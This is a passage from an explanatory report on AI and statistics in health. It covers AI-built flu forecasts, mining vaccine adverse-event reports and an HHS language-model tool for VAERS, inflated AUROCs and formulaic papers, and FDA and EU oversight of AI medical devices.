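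Google then entered the hubs with a revised system that combines several AI-written models. It began submitting weekly flu forecasts for every state when the 2025–26 competition opened in November, so later revisions could not leak into them. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined forecast consistently matched or beat the hubs' ensembles for flu, covid-19 and RSV. According to Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, it had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. The CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* on September 30, 2026, and on the same day Shamsi (2026) wrote in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that the agency had found Google's model the best at forecasting flu admissions.

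This is strong evidence that AI can now write forecasting models as good as those of expert teams. One season of results doesn't show that Google's will stay at the top of the rankings, since these change a lot from year to year, as Influpaint's did. It also doesn't show that better forecasts led hospitals to prepare better.

In October 2026 the CDC promoted a new tool that predicts flu peaks up to three weeks early, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). Peak predictions are hard to check in real time because forecasters can identify the peak week only after admissions have fallen. There is only one national peak a year, so it will take many winters to tell skill from luck, though separate forecasts for each state will help.

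### Mining reports of side effects

Clinical trials are too small to detect very rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports of health problems after a product goes on sale. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run jointly, has accepted reports since 1990. Anyone can submit a report without having to show that the vaccine caused the problem.

Analysts search such databases for events that appear unusually often with one product. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Let $a$ be the number of reports for the product that mention the event and $b$ the number that don't, and let $c$ and $d$ be the same counts for all other products. Then

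$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

For example, 10 of 100 reports for one vaccine might mention seizures, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports for all other products. The shares are 10% and 1%, so the PRR is 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5 to 18, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this pair on its own. A common rule treats a pair as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, and there are at least three reports.

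As in searches for new uses of old drugs, checking thousands of pairs still produces some false signals by chance, particularly when the numbers are small. If a product has only ten reports and one mentions seizures, its PRR is also 10. Many systems therefore shrink the ratio towards 1 when there is little data, for example by adding 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. In the first example, the expected number is 1, so the ratio becomes 10.5/1.5, or 7. For the product with ten reports, the expected number is 0.1, so the ratio falls to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5.

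### Why a signal gives neither a rate nor a cause

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) does not use the number of people who received the product. Ten reports of seizures could come from 100,000 doses (one report per 10,000 doses) or from 10 million (one per million), and the PRR would be the same. The reports also do not show how many seizures went unreported.

The ratio also depends on what else people report.

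| What happens | Reports of seizures | All reports for the vaccine | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A news story prompts 20 more people who had seizures to report them | 30 | 120 | 25 |
| Instead, 900 more people report a sore arm | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

The number of seizures is the same in all three rows. Publicity can therefore create or strengthen a signal, and many reports of minor complaints can hide one. Changes to the database can also mislead people. In May 2025, the public VAERS files began to include reports of the same event from additional sources. CDC's *About The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that these reports do not represent additional events.

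Even a high rate would not show that the vaccine caused the illness, because people also fall ill after vaccination for other reasons. If one person in a million develops a condition each week, about 10 of every 10 million people vaccinated will develop it in the following week, even if the vaccine has no effect on it.

### Testing a signal

The next step is to check medical records that show who was vaccinated, when, and who fell ill. The CDC uses its Vaccine Safety Datalink for this, and the FDA uses its BEST system. A separate CDC project, the Clinical Immunization Safety Assessment, also helps investigate signals.

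One method compares different periods in the same people. Suppose the records cover 2 million vaccinated people. Twelve develop a condition in the first week after vaccination, and an average of two a week develop it over the next six weeks. The risk in the first week is six times the later risk, and the excess is 10 cases, or five per million people vaccinated. Because people are compared with themselves, lasting differences between them, such as chronic illness, can't explain the result. When a condition develops slowly or its onset is hard to date, researchers have to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which is subject to the same confounding as estimates of treatment benefits from records.

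Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a republished Wired article, describes two real problems that VAERS has picked up. One was a rare clotting disorder in some people who had the Johnson & Johnson covid-19 vaccine, and the other was rare cases of heart inflammation, particularly in younger males, after mRNA vaccines. The clotting disorder suited this kind of monitoring because so few people would have developed it by coincidence.

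Autism is a much harder subject for a reporting system. It is common, has no clear date of onset, and often becomes noticeable at about the age when children have several vaccinations, so many parents will see signs of it soon after a vaccination by coincidence. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reports that researchers studied the supposed link with vaccines for decades and that the medical establishment flatly rejects it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, had produced no evidence for the link by August 2026, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

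### Language models for vaccine reports

Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), is developing a language model to analyse VAERS. The FDA began building it in December 2023, before Kennedy took office. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an early entry in the department's list of AI projects, describes a modest tool that answers FDA reviewers' one-off queries and formats the results as they need. The entry classes the project as affecting neither rights nor safety.

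A later HHS list, published in early 2026, describes a more ambitious tool that would find patterns in the reports and generate hypotheses about vaccines' negative effects. Mother Jones reported that the tool had not yet been deployed. HHS did not respond to the reporters' request for comment, so these entries are the department's main public account of the project.

Paul Offit, a paediatrician and former CDC adviser, criticises VAERS as a noisy system with no control group. Leslie Lenert, who used to direct the CDC's informatics centre, points out that VAERS doesn't record how many people had each vaccine. He also notes that language models can invent convincing claims. Lenert is not surprised by the project, since government scientists have used older language software on VAERS for years.

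Some experts also fear that Kennedy could use the tool's hypotheses to argue against vaccines. Officials have already drawn strong conclusions from VAERS without such a tool. Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's head of vaccines, blamed covid-19 vaccination for the deaths of at least ten children in a memo that reportedly cited no evidence. The deaths came from VAERS reports that FDA staff had already reviewed. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners publicly objected to the stricter rules Prasad proposed.

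Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, thinks language models could find safety problems that nobody has noticed. This is plausible because a model could read the written descriptions in thousands of reports and connect details that standard codes leave out. But Goodman also expects many false alerts and worries about who would check them after deep staffing cuts at the CDC.

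If a tool proposes 1,000 harmful effects and 10 are real, a follow-up study with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate will confirm 8 of the real ones and about 50 of the false ones. Only about 14% of the confirmed effects would be real, so investigators would have to test them again in separate records before changing any advice on vaccination.

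## How claims are published, checked and regulated

Most findings in medical machine learning reach doctors and regulators through journals, and researchers and editors prefer striking results. That preference can make models look better than they are, even when every calculation is correct.

Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.77 and a test measures it with a standard error of 0.03. One test has a 16% chance of giving 0.80 or more. A team that runs up to ten independent versions of the analysis, stopping when one reaches 0.80, has an 82% chance of success. When it succeeds, it reports an AUROC of about 0.82 on average. In practice the versions reuse the same patients, so their results are similar and the chance of success is lower. The reported AUROC still tends to be too high, because few people rework an analysis that has already given the answer they wanted.

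### AUROCs just above round numbers

Researchers often describe an AUROC above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as excellent and above 0.9 as outstanding. These labels have no scientific basis, but they give researchers targets. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that researchers were aiming for these thresholds. They wrote a program that extracted 306,888 AUROC values, about a third of them confidence limits, from PubMed abstracts. They then counted the main estimates in each 0.01-wide interval and compared the counts with a smooth curve.

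Too many values fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. The values came from many different diseases and patients, so nothing in medicine should make 0.81 much more common than 0.79. The most likely explanation is that many researchers who got 0.79 changed something and tried again, or reported a different model, while those who got 0.81 stopped.

Rounding can't explain the pattern, because the team left out values with only one decimal place, such as a 0.79 reported as 0.8. Editors probably didn't cause all of it by rejecting weaker models, because the pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. Researchers may still have decided not to submit their weaker results, or kept them out of the abstract.

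White and colleagues list many ways to push a score over a threshold. A team can try several methods of filling in missing values, drop patients who are hard to predict, or pick the random split that gives the best test result. Some researchers do these things believing they are standard practice. The excess of scores just above thresholds came to thousands out of roughly 214,000, so it doesn't show that most published AUROCs are inflated. But the method can't detect inflation that ends far from a threshold or identify which papers are at fault.

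### Overstated conclusions

Researchers can also overstate a result in words, which is called spin. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined 62 papers from 2019 presenting models for predicting cancer outcomes. In 35 (56%), the researchers used words too strong for the evidence, such as "excellent" or "perfect".

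In 15 papers, the results did not match the methods section. Thirteen included analyses that the methods section had not described, often a comparison between machine learning and regression. The other two omitted results. One included results for only two of its five planned algorithms, and the other for only the "most robust" of four models.

Researchers often compared models, but the comparisons were weak. In 32 papers, they compared their own models in the discussion section without having stated this as an aim or calculated how many patients they would need to detect a difference.

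### Formulaic papers from a US health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and takes blood from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages can load hundreds of variables into a statistics program. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) investigated how people were using the data.

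The team, mostly at the University of Surrey, searched for papers whose titles contained "NHANES", a word such as "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the 341 papers, from 147 journals, that linked one predictor to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

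Most of these papers used ordinary regression rather than machine learning. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools sped up the coding and writing, and that paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced articles, were responsible for some of the growth. The timing only partly fits the AI explanation, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to account for that year's jump. The researchers stress that they are not claiming any individual paper came from a mill.

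Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a different significant association or a new version of an earlier one. No paper corrected for the other 27. The Surrey team did so with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{m\,c}, \qquad c = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$$

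where $k$ is the rank and $m$ the number of tests. With 28 tests, $c$ is about 3.93. The 13th smallest p-value, for inflammatory bowel disease, was 0.002, and the limit at that rank was 0.0059, so it passed. The next two, for muscle mass and a measure of waist size, were both 0.008 and missed the limit of 0.0068. Only 13 of the 28 associations survived.

That number depends on the correction method. The better-known Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out $c$, and all 28 results would have survived it, because every p-value was below 0.05. But those 28 are only the published tests. If researchers had also tried 172 other variables and found nothing, only the same 13 would survive Benjamini–Hochberg. Nobody knows how many tests researchers ran and discarded, so no correction can be exact.

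Researchers also chose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, only four used all the available survey years. Two of the 14 tested for a link between the index and diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although the survey had covered diabetes since 1999. Researchers may have had good reasons for some of these choices, but trying different years is another way to find a significant result.

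### The same paper several times over

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same predictor against the same condition in the same population as at least one other paper. Six papers published within a year tested a diet and lifestyle score against chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

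To see how easily someone could produce more such papers, the researchers had language models rewrite three published ones with slightly different numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, most of it spent correcting mistakes. A leading plagiarism checker found no source that matched more than 5% of the text, the usual threshold for concern. The researchers did not test whether editors or reviewers would have recognized the papers as rewrites.

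Repetition can make a weak finding look established. One NHANES analysis found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. Three papers with simpler analyses reported the link, and together they have about 15 times as many citations as the first analysis.

The growth extends beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) projected publication trends from 2014–2022 forward for 36 health data sources. For nine of them, the number of papers rose well above the forecast, and the papers also showed increasingly similar titles or a sudden shift in where their authors worked. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these nine sources in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. Papers using the FDA's database of drug side effects increased 5.6-fold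 in three years. These papers are a particular risk because a mass-produced paper can present a reporting ratio as evidence that a drug is dangerous.

Papers above the trend are not necessarily bad. UK Biobank, for example, released new data during the period, which may explain some of the growth. Spick and colleagues couldn't distinguish paper mills from individuals working quickly with a chatbot. China accounted for most of the growth, but US authors drove the rise in papers on TriNetX, a commercial network of hospital records. Many of the TriNetX papers were aimed at conferences.

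### Journals' new rules

After *Science* reported the problem, PLOS and Frontiers announced that they would no longer consider papers based on NHANES alone, and would require further work such as an experiment or data from another source. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the rejection rate for such papers at *PLOS ONE* rose from 40% to 94%. They worry that rules this strict will also shut out honest early-stage research.

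Other journals are less restrictive. The *Journal of Global Health* introduced a checklist for analyses of open data. The *Journal of Epidemiology* still considers such studies but rejects many without review. In *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, two of its editors, Katanoda and Goto (2026), doubt that checklists will help much, because a language model can fill them in.

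Spick and colleagues would prefer to control access to data and make researchers register their analyses in advance. Access control has a mixed record. Researchers must apply for individual records from the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, yet the number of papers using its data nearly tripled in three years. Registration addresses the problem more directly, since it would show how many questions each team had asked.

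### Fewer models, or more exploration

In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) describe 12 obstacles to useful models, which arise from the models' context, data, design and analysis, and from scientific culture. They want researchers to build fewer but better models, and funders to spend more on validating models, studying their effects on care and putting them into use. A review cited by White and colleagues supports this argument, as it found only seven of 606 published covid-19 models potentially useful.

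Most defences of exploratory research come from people responding to the journals' new rules. PLOS itself says that rigorous studies of public databases help generate hypotheses. Katanoda and Goto add that open data give early-career researchers a rare chance to gain experience, and let researchers anywhere study population health without collecting their own data. Few people would object to this kind of work if researchers labelled it as exploratory and said how many associations they had tested.

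Even before AI, researchers seldom reported correcting for multiple tests. *Results of Observational Studies* examined abstracts from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running US project, and found more than 2,000 reported associations. None of the abstracts mentioned such a correction. In the few cases where a randomised trial had addressed the same question, its results agreed with the study's about one time in five.

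The two positions are compatible because prediction models and exploratory associations serve different purposes. A prediction model is meant for use on patients, so a new one has little value unless someone will test it. Improving an existing model is often a better use of the same data. An association can be worth publishing as a hypothesis, but the vitamin D papers suggest that calling it one won't by itself stop readers from treating repetition as confirmation.

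### Checklists, appraisal and registration

Several tools exist to make these faults visible.

| Tool | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Lists what authors should report about a prediction model, such as the source of the data and the handling of missing values | Bad methods that the authors describe fully |
| PROBAST+AI | Gives reviewers questions for judging risk of bias in the data, predictors, outcome and analysis | Faults that the authors leave out |
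| CONSORT-AI | Adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, such as the software version and how staff used its output | Trials that nobody publishes |
| Registration | Records the planned outcome and analysis before the results are known | Analyses that came before the registration |
| Sharing data and code | Lets others repeat the work and find errors | Errors that nobody looks for |

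Researchers often ignore reporting guidelines. In the cancer review, only five of the 62 teams mentioned one, and two of those five used a guideline designed for a different kind of study. None made a protocol available. These papers predate TRIPOD+AI, but *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes registration, full TRIPOD+AI reporting and routine code sharing as still nearly absent from research on diagnosing appendicitis in children. None of the 41 trials in Plana's review met every item of CONSORT-AI.

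It is less certain that following the guidelines makes a study better. Careful teams are more likely to use them, so a simple comparison of papers with and without a checklist would exaggerate the benefit. The guidelines most clearly help people detect problems. Gibson and colleagues used TRIPOD+AI to show that the Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets had no documented origin, but by then researchers had published more than 100 articles based on them. Similarly, registration did not stop the Taiwanese ECG team from changing its main outcome, but it let reviewers see the change. Guidelines and registration would prevent more harm if editors checked papers against both before accepting them.

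### What the FDA requires

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States usually needs the FDA's permission. Nearly all AI devices go through the 510(k) route, where the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That earlier product may itself have had little testing. A new kind of device can go through the De Novo route, which requires its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

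Two studies counted the public evidence behind authorised devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered devices authorised up to August 2024. The second study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), continued to December 2025 and looked for stronger evidence.

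| Public evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 of 903 | 56% |
| A linked trial registration | 34 of 1,357 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 of 1,357 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed article | 12 of 1,357 | 0.9% |
| A test of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 of 1,357 | 0.2% |

The figure in the first row is much higher because a performance study can be a test of accuracy on old scans. The figures in the other rows are probably too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and found articles mainly through those trials. They could therefore miss a trial that a university ran after the device went on sale. Only three of 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, and even if the true counts were several times higher, most devices would still have no public evidence that they help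 patients.

### Recalls

Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. A US recall can mean a correction, such as a software fix, or removal from the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 60 recalled devices out of 950. These devices had 182 recalls in all, 43% of them within a year of clearance, which is about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

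Devices with less evidence had more recalls. In Ren's data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty.

This doesn't show that a study would have prevented the recalls. Software sold as part of a machine had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and Lee's analysis did not adjust for that difference. Ren's analysis adjusted for it and many other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, it estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault, so a rarely used device may have no recalls even if it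 works badly.

### Monitoring and decision support

Manufacturers must report serious malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them too. But these reports did not reliably show which AI devices had problems. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's database or in safety notices from 18 European countries. A gradual loss of accuracy is especially hard to report, because no single wrong answer proves it.

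In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor an AI device's performance after sale, but guidance is not binding. Separate guidance, completed in December 2024, lets a company submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can retrain the model within agreed limits without applying again each time. Lee and colleagues go further and suggest that clearances should expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

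Some software is exempt from this review. Under a 2016 US law, a program that advises clinicians is not a medical device if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse images or signals and the clinician can check the basis for its advice. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that a sepsis alarm would still count as a device. It relaxed other parts of that guidance in January 2026, including the limits on programs that give a single recommendation.

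### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes many healthcare uses of AI as "high risk", as Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, document their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2027 as the date when these requirements would start to apply to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. In the meantime, the EU's existing rules on medical devices require manufacturers to issue a public safety notice when they correct a fault in a device already in use.
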